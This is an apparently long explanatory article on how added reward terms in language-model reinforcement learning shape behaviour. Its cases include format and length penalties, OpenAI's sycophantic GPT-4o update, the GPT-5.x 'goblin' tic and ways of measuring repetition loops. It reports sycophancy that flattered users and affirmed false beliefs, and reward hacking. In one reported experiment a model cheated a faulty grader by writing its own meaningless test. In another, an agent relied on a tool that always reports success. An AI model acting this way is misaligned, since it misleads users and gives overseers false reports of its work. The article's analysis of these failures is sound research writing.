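The effect on performance also depends on the language. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese or German questions never reasoned consistently in the language of the question by the end of training. A language-consistency reward raised the German model's consistency from 0.0 to 99.9 per cent, but lowered its performance. This was a much larger change in consistency than in DeepSeek's comparison, where the model was already mostly consistent. By contrast, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025)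 found that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A language reward probably does little harm to performance when the model already reasons well in the target language.

The reward did not eliminate language mixing in R1. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports examples, and a Nature Asia press release on the peer-reviewed R1 paper lists mixing among the model's limitations. DeepSeek also removed mixed-language reasoning from the data for a later round of fine-tuning, so R1's readability is not due to the reward alone.

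### A right answer without its box

Format rewards can do more damage, especially early in training. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training in following instructions. They used GRPO on problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. On two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they compared a plain accuracy reward with one that also required a particular format, such as a final answer inside a LaTeX box:

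| Response | Accuracy reward only | With the format rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct format | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 | −1 |

Under the format rule, a wrong answer in a box gets a higher reward than a right answer without one. Suppose a base model rarely uses the box, and in a group of eight rollouts, one is right but unboxed, one is wrong but boxed, and six are wrong and unboxed. The boxed wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven rollouts, including the right answer, each get −0.38. With the accuracy reward alone, the right answer would get 2.65 and the boxed wrong answer −0.38.

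Llama-3.1-8B often failed to follow the format at first. Under the format rule, its responses quickly grew longer but no more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. The arithmetic above can explain Llama's failure better than Qwen's, since a model that already uses the box gets few format penalties.

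Zeng and colleagues plot the losses as curves but do not give numbers. Without a format reward, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 per cent for Llama and from 40.3 to 55.2 per cent for Qwen, which gives a rough idea of how much improvement a format reward could prevent. If Llama gained nothing under the format rule, it missed an improvement of about 11 points.

The models did not exploit a flaw to score well, so calling this reward hacking would be misleading. But the benefit still did not justify the harm. Readers may want reasoning in one language, whereas the box mainly helps a program find the answer. DeepSeek says it requires a set answer format in mathematics so that answers can be checked reliably and automatically. Zeng and colleagues dropped the format rule, arguing that answers should stay checkable while the model keeps as much freedom as possible.

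A milder requirement can achieve the same purpose. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), the checker looked for the answer only between two markers and gave 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, so a right answer outside the markers scored the same as a wrong one. The base model soon learned the format without a separate reward for it, partly because the prompt already produced well-formatted responses most of the time. A model that never used the markers would never earn a reward and so have nothing to learn from.

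*PrAg-PO* (2026) found that simple format rewards added to the accuracy reward often worked best, and that more restrictive rules could lower accuracy. One rule allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the model from writing gibberish there. The rule led to early collapse and much lower accuracy.

### Format rewards that help

Rewarding format can improve results when the task depends on it. *MCP Bridge* (2025) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to select software tools. It measured their success by F1, which, like the emotion score in *AffectGPT-R1*, combines precision and recall.

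| Reward | 4 billion parameters, F1 (%) | 8 billion parameters, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection only | 61.3 | 68.6 |
| Format only | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| Both | 67.4 | 73.4 |

Adding the format reward raised F1 by about 6 points in the smaller model and 5 in the larger. The format reward alone did almost as well as both rewards together, perhaps because the models already chose suitable tools but wrote the calls incorrectly. Each figure is the best result from several training algorithms, so small differences mean little.

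The effect of a format reward can also vary between benchmarks. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained a judge model from the same starting point with and without a format reward. Adding the reward raised agreement from 42.9 to 49.7 per cent on JudgeBench and from 77.9 to 79.7 on RewardBench, but lowered it from 63.4 to 60.7 on RMB and from 60.9 to 59.3 on RM-Bench. The paper argues that without the format reward, the model tends to give a verdict without reasoning first, which makes it more prone to bias.

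Rewarding a model for using a particular element of a format is riskier. *ATLAS* (2026) trained a vision-language model to use special "functional tokens" in its visual reasoning and rewarded it for producing them. It also used a format reward, a length penalty and a penalty for overusing the tokens. Without the overuse penalty, the model produced up to 18.7 functional tokens per response, and its average accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, fell from 51.3 to 47.0 per cent. This reward hacking resembles the empty steps that models wrote to collect step scores.

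The other two terms did no visible harm in *ATLAS*. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points without the format reward. Removing the length penalty made responses 43.8 per cent longer without measurably improving accuracy, so the penalty saved computation.

### Brevity and difficulty

Brevity rewards save computation, but their effect on accuracy depends on whether the model needed the reasoning that it leaves out. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, studied this with a simple reward:

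r = y − L / L_max

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the reasoning and L_max is the limit. Using an extra quarter of the limit increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 25 percentage points. A model that maximises this reward would therefore give up a 20-point gain in accuracy to save that much text.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with this reward and sorted the MATH problems into four groups by the model's accuracy before training. Reasoning became shorter in all four. Accuracy changed little on problems the model had solved less than a quarter of the time, since there were few right answers to lose, and fell only slightly on those it had solved more than three quarters of the time. In the two middle groups, accuracy rose on a notable share of problems, which He and colleagues attribute to the model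 no longer overriding correct reasoning with unnecessary steps.

That explanation may overstate the effect of brevity. The comparison is with the untrained model, and the reward also includes y, so some of the improvement could come from ordinary accuracy training. Separating the two effects would require the same breakdown for a model trained on accuracy alone.

The benefit also did not last. In a longer study of Qwen3-4B under the same reward, reasoning first became shorter while accuracy held, but average length later rose again. Most of the increase came from wrong answers, some of them incoherent. He et al. suspect that continued pressure for brevity damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

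Their main experiments do include a run rewarded for accuracy alone, which they compare with three methods that adjust the length term to the question. ALP weakens the length penalty on harder questions, DAST sets a length budget by difficulty, and CARE is their own method. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. The competition columns average the three harder benchmarks, AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026.

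| Training | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens | Competitions (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 4,834 | 40.2 | 13,159 |
| Accuracy only | 91.5 | 2,962 | 42.5 | 9,368 |
| ALP | 90.6 | 2,547 | 43.0 | 9,003 |
| DAST | 86.7 | 4,670 | 29.9 | 14,191 |
| CARE | 92.4 | 2,618 | 45.7 | 8,336 |

Compared with accuracy-only training, ALP used 14 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 4 per cent fewer on the competitions. Accuracy changed by less than a point, so any harm was too small to detect. DAST scored 4.8 points lower on MATH-500 and 12.6 lower on the competitions, and its responses were longer than those from accuracy-only training, so brevity cannot explain the loss. However, He and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves, and DAST might do better with other settings.

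Most of the shortening happened without any length term. He and colleagues credit CARE with cutting the average length over all four benchmarks by almost 38 per cent, but accuracy-only training cut it by 30 per cent. Training cut responses off at 6,144 tokens, less than half the untrained model's average on the competitions. This limit probably acted as a hidden length penalty, as Yeo and colleagues suggested for their own runs.

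CARE avoids one of the problems with GRPO described earlier. For each question, it splits the sampled responses into a shorter and a longer half, and the reward favours the length of whichever half is more accurate. If the halves are equally accurate, the length term disappears. This is always the case when all the answers are right or all are wrong, so length alone can never decide the advantages.

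### When a long right answer counts as wrong

On easy questions, a model may not need most of its reasoning. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could still answer GSM8K questions correctly after its reasoning was cut by 90 per cent. It also warns that too strong a length penalty can reduce the reward for a long correct answer almost to zero. Accuracy then collapses once responses become too short for the model to work out the answer.

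*ExpThink* (2026) varied the reward for correct but overly long answers. At 0, such answers earned no more than wrong ones, and the model learned to write very short responses and became much less accurate. A reward of 0.3 recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The default of 0.5 gave 82.2 per cent on MATH-500 with an average of 1,417 tokens, and 28.8 per cent on AIME 2024 with 5,350. Raising the reward to 0.7 improved accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks but made responses over 50 per cent longer. *ExpThink* keeps 0.5 on the grounds that the longer responses are impractical on an ordinary computing budget.

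When a length penalty ignores what each step contributes, accuracy falls most on harder benchmarks. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), applying the same penalty to every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Dividing a fixed total penalty evenly among the steps worked better, averaging 53.4 per cent accuracy with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method divides the penalty unevenly and reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, a quarter fewer.

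A weak length penalty may have little effect on either response length or accuracy. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a plain length penalty shortened reasoning on AMC competition problems by 5.9 per cent, and accuracy fell from 81.3 to 80.3 per cent. If this is the usual set of 40 problems, with eight attempts at each, the difference in accuracy is three responses out of 320.

*Learning When to Stop* (2025) says a model is reward hacking when it gives up accuracy for shorter reasoning, but this is really a trade-off. To prevent it, the paper centred the length penalty on zero within each group of rollouts, so that the group's total reward could rise only if accuracy improved. The penalty could still lower accuracy. A likely reason is that training compares individual rollouts, and a shorter correct rollout scores higher than a longer correct one whatever the group's total.

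A decline in accuracy may also come partly from the accuracy reward itself. When accuracy declined in *GRPO-LEAD* (2025), turning off the length reward did not fully solve the problem. The paper concludes that the right-or-wrong accuracy reward caused the decline and the length reward only sped it up. The paper then changed the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1. A correct answer of average length earns 1, so an attempt has a positive expected reward only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

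Developers who keep length penalties often relax them on hard questions. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises responses only as they approach the length limit, and multiplies the penalty on correct answers by s^γ, where s is the share of the group's answers that are correct. With γ = 1, a correct answer to a question that the model solves one time in eight gets an eighth of the full penalty. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) applies a length penalty only in groups where the share of successful responses exceeds a threshold. Xiaomi keeps the penalty because it slows the growth in tokens during training and because Xiaomi found that it also improves generalisation.

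## Two ChatGPT updates changed by an added reward

In most of the cases so far, a program could compute the main reward by checking whether an answer was right. ChatGPT also gets questions without a single right answer, such as how to word an apology or whether a business idea is any good. OpenAI therefore trains it on a mixture of reward signals that measure whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them.

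OpenAI has twice linked an unwanted habit to a reward signal it had added to this mixture. In April 2025 an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and from late 2025 ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often. Both explanations rest mainly on OpenAI's accounts, and the evidence is much stronger for the explanation of the goblin mentions.

### Rewarding the thumbs-up

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based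 on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Within days, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

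OpenAI called this an "early assessment". It gave no reward formula or weights, no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no ablation. Later accounts tend to omit this caution. For example, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead novices, says that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new reward signal but doesn't mention the other changes.

It is unclear how new the signal was. In its first post, OpenAI said it already used thumbs ratings in training, but in the second it called the reward signal "additional". Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which is consistent with both descriptions.

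### Two small changes that add up

Adding a term can weaken an existing reward signal even if that signal's weight stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan and, with invented numbers, an honest response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the honest response leads by 0.2. If user feedback is added with weight w, the lead shrinks to 0.2 − 0.6w, and the flattering response scores higher once w exceeds one third.

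Now suppose that the weight is only 0.25, but some other change in the same update also favours agreement, by 0.1.

| Changes in the update | Lead of the honest response |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Feedback reward only | 0.05 |
| Other change only | 0.10 |
| Both | −0.05 |

Either change alone leaves the honest response ahead, but the two together put it behind. With GRPO's normalisation, even so narrow a reversal could push the model towards flattery at full strength. (OpenAI does not say which algorithm it used.)

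This would fit OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually. A single ablation would not settle the cause, because removing either the feedback reward or the other change from the full update would put the honest response ahead again. A fair test needs all four combinations, like the ones Xiao and colleagues ran for their visual score and repetition penalty. OpenAI says it often tests such changes separately before combining them, but it had no sycophancy test in its deployment process, so the separate tests may not have measured sycophancy.

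### Tests that shared the reward's bias

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

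An A/B test scored partly on thumbs ratings could hardly have revealed the problem. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in the test.

Collecting more ratings would not have helped. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Myra Cheng and others with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants higher on preference and trust.

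OpenAI says some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts say OpenAI launched the update because users in the tests had liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

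### A rollback to a model that also flattered

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

It then promised several changes to its process:

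- to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- to add sycophancy tests to the deployment process;
- to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first post, OpenAI had also said that it would revise how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

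The restored version, called GG internally, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included GG. The company kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain the flattery in the March version and can account for at most the difference between the two versions. OpenAI published no measurement of flattery in either one. This is the same baseline problem as with loops.

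### Sycophancy before preference training

Outside researchers cannot rerun the April update, but they have studied where sycophancy arises in other models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each main stage of training. The models first learned to predict text. They then went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, followed by preference training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

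The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with the user's stated opinions, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. There were nine comparisons, one for each model on each test. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

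OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by only 2.2 points during preference training, then from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent during training with verifiable rewards, the largest rise of any stage after supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy can therefore increase during training on rewards other than user ratings.

Yang and colleagues dispute the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation of the April update, because a model that is already sycophantic can become more so when its rewards change. They also studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and fixed sets of response pairs, not a reward based on live ratings. But their findings make it less surprising that the restored version also flattered users.

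Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and others fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they affirmed false beliefs more often. If users give a thumbs-up for warmth, a model trained on those ratings could also learn to affirm false beliefs, even if users don't reward that directly.

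### Goblins across conversations

OpenAI's other case concerns the word "goblin". According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, though OpenAI does not say how common either word was beforehand. It did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

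Most of the goblins were metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples that users reported, including "filthy little goblins" for ovens.

When a response calls an oven a goblin just once, the repetition is visible only by comparing many conversations. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the situation calls for, and they put repetition within a single response in a separate category. The repetition penalties in the earlier cases apply to repeated text within one response, so they would deduct nothing for a single mention of a goblin, even if every response contained one.

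A loop builds on text earlier in the same response. A tic spreads across separate conversations, which usually share no text, so it must come from the model's training or from instructions the conversations have in common. OpenAI notes that this habit crept in without the falling test score or spiking training metric that would normally point to a specific change.

### Comparing responses to the same task

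The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

This alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy prompt tells the model to use playful language, and people who choose it may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same prevented differences in subject matter between tasks from affecting the comparison.

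The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, it scored outputs with creature words higher than those without them. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention any.

The comparison is good evidence that outputs containing the words received higher rewards, although OpenAI gives neither the size of the difference nor the number of datasets. It doesn't show that the words themselves raised the score, because an output that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have earned the higher score. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in finished outputs and scoring them again would separate the two effects. Gao and colleagues tested their step rewards in a similar way, by inserting padding.

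The distinction may matter little for the model's behaviour. If playful responses score well and often mention goblins, an algorithm like GRPO makes the word "goblin" more probable too, even if it contributed nothing to the score.

### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the words also became more common without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

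Suppose mentions rise from 1 to 5 per cent of responses with the personality prompt and from 0.02 to 0.1 per cent without it (invented numbers). Both rates have grown fivefold, though the increases are 4 and 0.08 percentage points. A habit can therefore become more common everywhere and remain heavily concentrated in one setting. If both rates grow by the same factor and people use the personality as often as before, its share of all mentions stays the same.

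Some spread is expected because the same network answers with and without the prompt, so an update made in one condition can change behaviour in the other. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through later training. The reward is higher for playful outputs, some of which contain creature words, and the model starts to produce these words more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate these examples, including the creature words, and can then keep producing the words without the reward.

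OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 is a partial test of this account. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward, the fine-tuning examples or both could be responsible. OpenAI reports no run that removes only one of them.

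### Goblin training on small models

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under a single system prompt on thousands of responses that all mentioned a goblin, then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts.

How far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. After training with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the models' goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than the average with others, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt. When Llama was trained with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of responses with that prompt and still in 50.5 per cent with others.

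Zhao, Wu and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the way a model behaves without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour in every other role. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, whereas training under a distant prompt mostly changes one role. They used the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure distance. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, habits learned under more distant prompts stayed more confined. The average correlation between distance and confinement was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

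This seems to count against OpenAI's account, since the habit of mentioning goblins hardly spread when it was learned under a Nerdy-like prompt. However, earlier training changed the outcome. The figures below are the percentages of responses that mention goblins, averaged over three special prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the special prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
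| Special prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Default prompt, then special prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Training only under a special prompt left the habit's rate under other prompts at 0.4 per cent. In a model that had already learned the habit under the default prompt, the same training raised that rate from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. OpenAI's feedback loop could likewise teach a model the habit first, if creature examples entered the fine-tuning data for ordinary conversations. Further Nerdy training would then spread the habit more widely than before. OpenAI does not suggest this, but it would fit the habit's growth from one model to the next.

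Even the 0.4 per cent is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI reported a relative increase. If the model almost never mentioned goblins before, 0.4 per cent could be a large relative increase.

These models learned by imitation rather than from a reward, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The training prompt called the model an expert programmer, and a faulty grader let it pass by writing its own meaningless test. After training, it cheated in 49.8 per cent of responses under that prompt, 41.8 per cent without a system prompt, and 53.6 per cent under a prompt that told it not to engage in reward hacking. The faulty reward here was the main one, but the result supports OpenAI's point that a habit learned through reinforcement learning does not stay within the condition in which it was rewarded.

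### Getting rid of the goblins

Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant to the user's query.

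Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a 28 April post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out the instruction. Wired reported on it the same day, and OpenAI published its explanation a day later.

An instruction like this reduces the words in one product without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to remove the instruction. Filtering the data changes what the model learns, but a filter based on a word list misses any tic that nobody has noticed yet. It also leaves the playful style in place, so the model might start overusing another word.

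Zhao, Wu and colleagues instead propose limiting the spread by adding a KL penalty during training that keeps the model's responses under the default prompt close to those of the original model. In the goblin experiment with the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent for Qwen and from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent for Llama, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. In the programming experiment, a similar penalty reduced cheating to 0.2 per cent or less under every prompt tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but lost much of that gain. For ChatGPT, a penalty like the one they propose might have confined the goblin mentions to the Nerdy personality, although nobody has reported trying it on a model of that size.

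OpenAI's post gives no goblin counts for a model trained entirely after the reward and the data were removed, which would be the most direct test of its diagnosis. Outsiders cannot easily produce these counts themselves. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on verbal tics up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for any developer's newest models.

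## Measuring repetition and tracing it to a reward term

An overused word such as "goblin" is easy to count once someone has noticed it. A loop can consist of any words, so detecting loops requires measures that work on any text. These measures quantify how much a model repeats itself but don't identify the cause. Reasoning models also loop when trained without an auxiliary reward term, so attributing repetition to a term requires comparing training runs.

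### Four measures on a short loop

Suppose a model has to find the missing side x of a right triangle and writes:

> The hypotenuse is 10. One leg is 8. So x is 6. So x is 6. So x is 6. So x is 6.

This response has 24 words, if numbers and letters count as words. (Researchers often count tokens instead.)

One measure is the share of distinct n-grams. With n = 3, the response contains 22 overlapping runs of three words. Twelve of them are distinct, so the share is 55 per cent. A text that never repeats a three-word run scores 100 per cent.

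The longest repeated substring is the longest stretch of words that occurs at least twice, and its length is reported as a share of the response. Here the stretch is three copies of "So x is 6", which occurs first at the ninth word and again at the thirteenth. It is 12 words long, or 50 per cent of the response. If the two occurrences may not overlap, the longest stretch is 8 words, or 33 per cent, so a paper should state whether it allows overlap.

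The compression ratio can measure repetition because repetitive text takes up little space when compressed. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) describes a common type of compressor, which writes out new words but replaces any stretch that has occurred before with a pointer that gives the distance back and the number of words to copy. It would reduce the response above to 12 words and one pointer to go back 4 words and copy 12. If a pointer takes as much space as a word, the compressed text is 13/24 of the original size, or 54 per cent. Real compressors measure size in bits, and a pointer often takes fewer bits than a new word.

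Measuring the share of responses cut off at the length limit requires no analysis of the text. If the limit is 24 words and only one of the model's eight responses to a question is cut off, the share is one in eight.

Two more 24-word texts show where the text measures fail. One repeats its conclusion in different words: "So x is 6. Therefore x equals 6. Thus we get 6. Our answer remains 6." The other is a sound proof that n² + n is always even, which checks each remainder when n is divided by 4: "Remainder 0 gives an even sum. Remainder 1 gives an even sum", and so on up to remainder 3.

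| Text | Distinct three-word runs | Longest repeated substring | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop above | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| The same loop with 40 copies of "So x is 6" | 7% | 93% | 8% |
| Reworded loop | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Proof by cases | 64% | 21% | 54% |

The reworded loop scores as fully varied on all three measures. The proof compresses exactly as well as the loop, although every line of the proof is needed. Length helps to distinguish the proof from the loop, because a loop can continue until the length limit, while a proof by cases ends once it has covered every case. But length also distorts the measures, since any long text reuses common phrases. Computing the measures over fixed-size windows avoids this distortion.

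The share of outputs cut off at the length limit includes reworded loops that never end. But it also includes sound reasoning that needed more tokens, and it excludes loops that the model exits before the limit.

### What counts as a loop

Many studies report a loop rate, the share of responses that repeat themselves beyond some threshold. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* counts a response as looping if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times. When the researchers tried a looser rule, 10 appearances of a 10-gram, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4 to 49 per cent. They read the extra cases and found nearly all were harmless repetition, such as a calculation that kept using the same expression.

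Loosening the threshold can change which of two models loops more often. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs looped more often than the much smaller OpenThinker3-1.5B under the strict rule (37 per cent against 30 per cent), but less often under the loose rule (64 per cent against 84 per cent).

Strict rules also miss some repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "soft loops", in which a model continues a list but gives the same answer in entry after entry. If the entries are short and numbered, the changing numbers prevent any long exact match. *Right On Q* (2026) covers this case by instructing human labellers to count text as stuck if a unit recurs about eight times in a row, or for about 1,000 characters, even if a counter or a word or two changes. The labellers do not count tables and case lists that cover distinct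 cases and then stop, or a derivation that the model redoes in different words.

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a response as looping only if it also reaches the length limit. This requirement excludes deliberate restatement, but it would also exclude the repetitive responses that triggered the collapse in PURE if they ended with their accepted answers before reaching the limit.

Loop rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Duan and colleagues report 3.3 per cent, or one problem in thirty. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 56.8 per cent for the same model and benchmark. That paper counts a response as looping if the response has more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarts at "Step 1", repeats a step heading or has over 10 per cent duplicate paragraphs. The two papers may also have used different model settings,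 so the different definitions may not explain the whole gap.

Detecting reworded repetition requires a measure of meaning. Duan and colleagues used the model's internal activations to show that ideas repeat before wording does. They sorted the sentences of looping responses into 200 clusters based on these activations, then looked for the point where the reasoning began to cycle through the same few clusters.

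### Reading training curves term by term

Developers usually watch the average total reward during training, which can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose accuracy falls from 60 to 55 per cent while an auxiliary score, weighted at 0.5, climbs from 0.4 to 0.9. The total then rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

*Learning to Present* (2026) describes using GRPO to train an agent to make slides. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from about −1.0 towards 0 while the agent settled on a single tool, which reviews the slide deck without changing it and always reports success. The tools that did useful work could fail and earn negative rewards. The paper attributes the agent's reliance on the review tool to several causes, including a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step and the lack of a KL penalty.

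Logging each reward term separately makes such a shift visible. The warning sign is an auxiliary term that keeps rising while accuracy on questions outside the training set stalls or falls. Accuracy on the training questions is less reliable because the model can memorise answers to questions it sees many times. In the film-trailer agent, the process reward and the outcome score diverged in this way after update 30.

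Under GRPO, a reward term with a flat average can still determine the advantages in groups where all answers get the same accuracy reward. Logging should therefore include how much each term varies within groups, and how often it varies in groups where accuracy does not. Average length should also be plotted separately for right and wrong answers, since padding in wrong answers may not show up in the overall average.

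MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used this kind of monitoring to detect a bias in its learned reward models. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that these models gave long responses higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Tests and corrections before training often failed to prevent the problem, so the company checked during training whether responses were getting longer without improving task success, and recalibrated the reward model when they were.

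If an auxiliary reward term rises while accuracy stalls, the correlation doesn't show that the term caused the stall. Accuracy may have stalled because the model had learned what it could from the data, and the term may have kept rising without doing harm.

### Stopping a loop during generation

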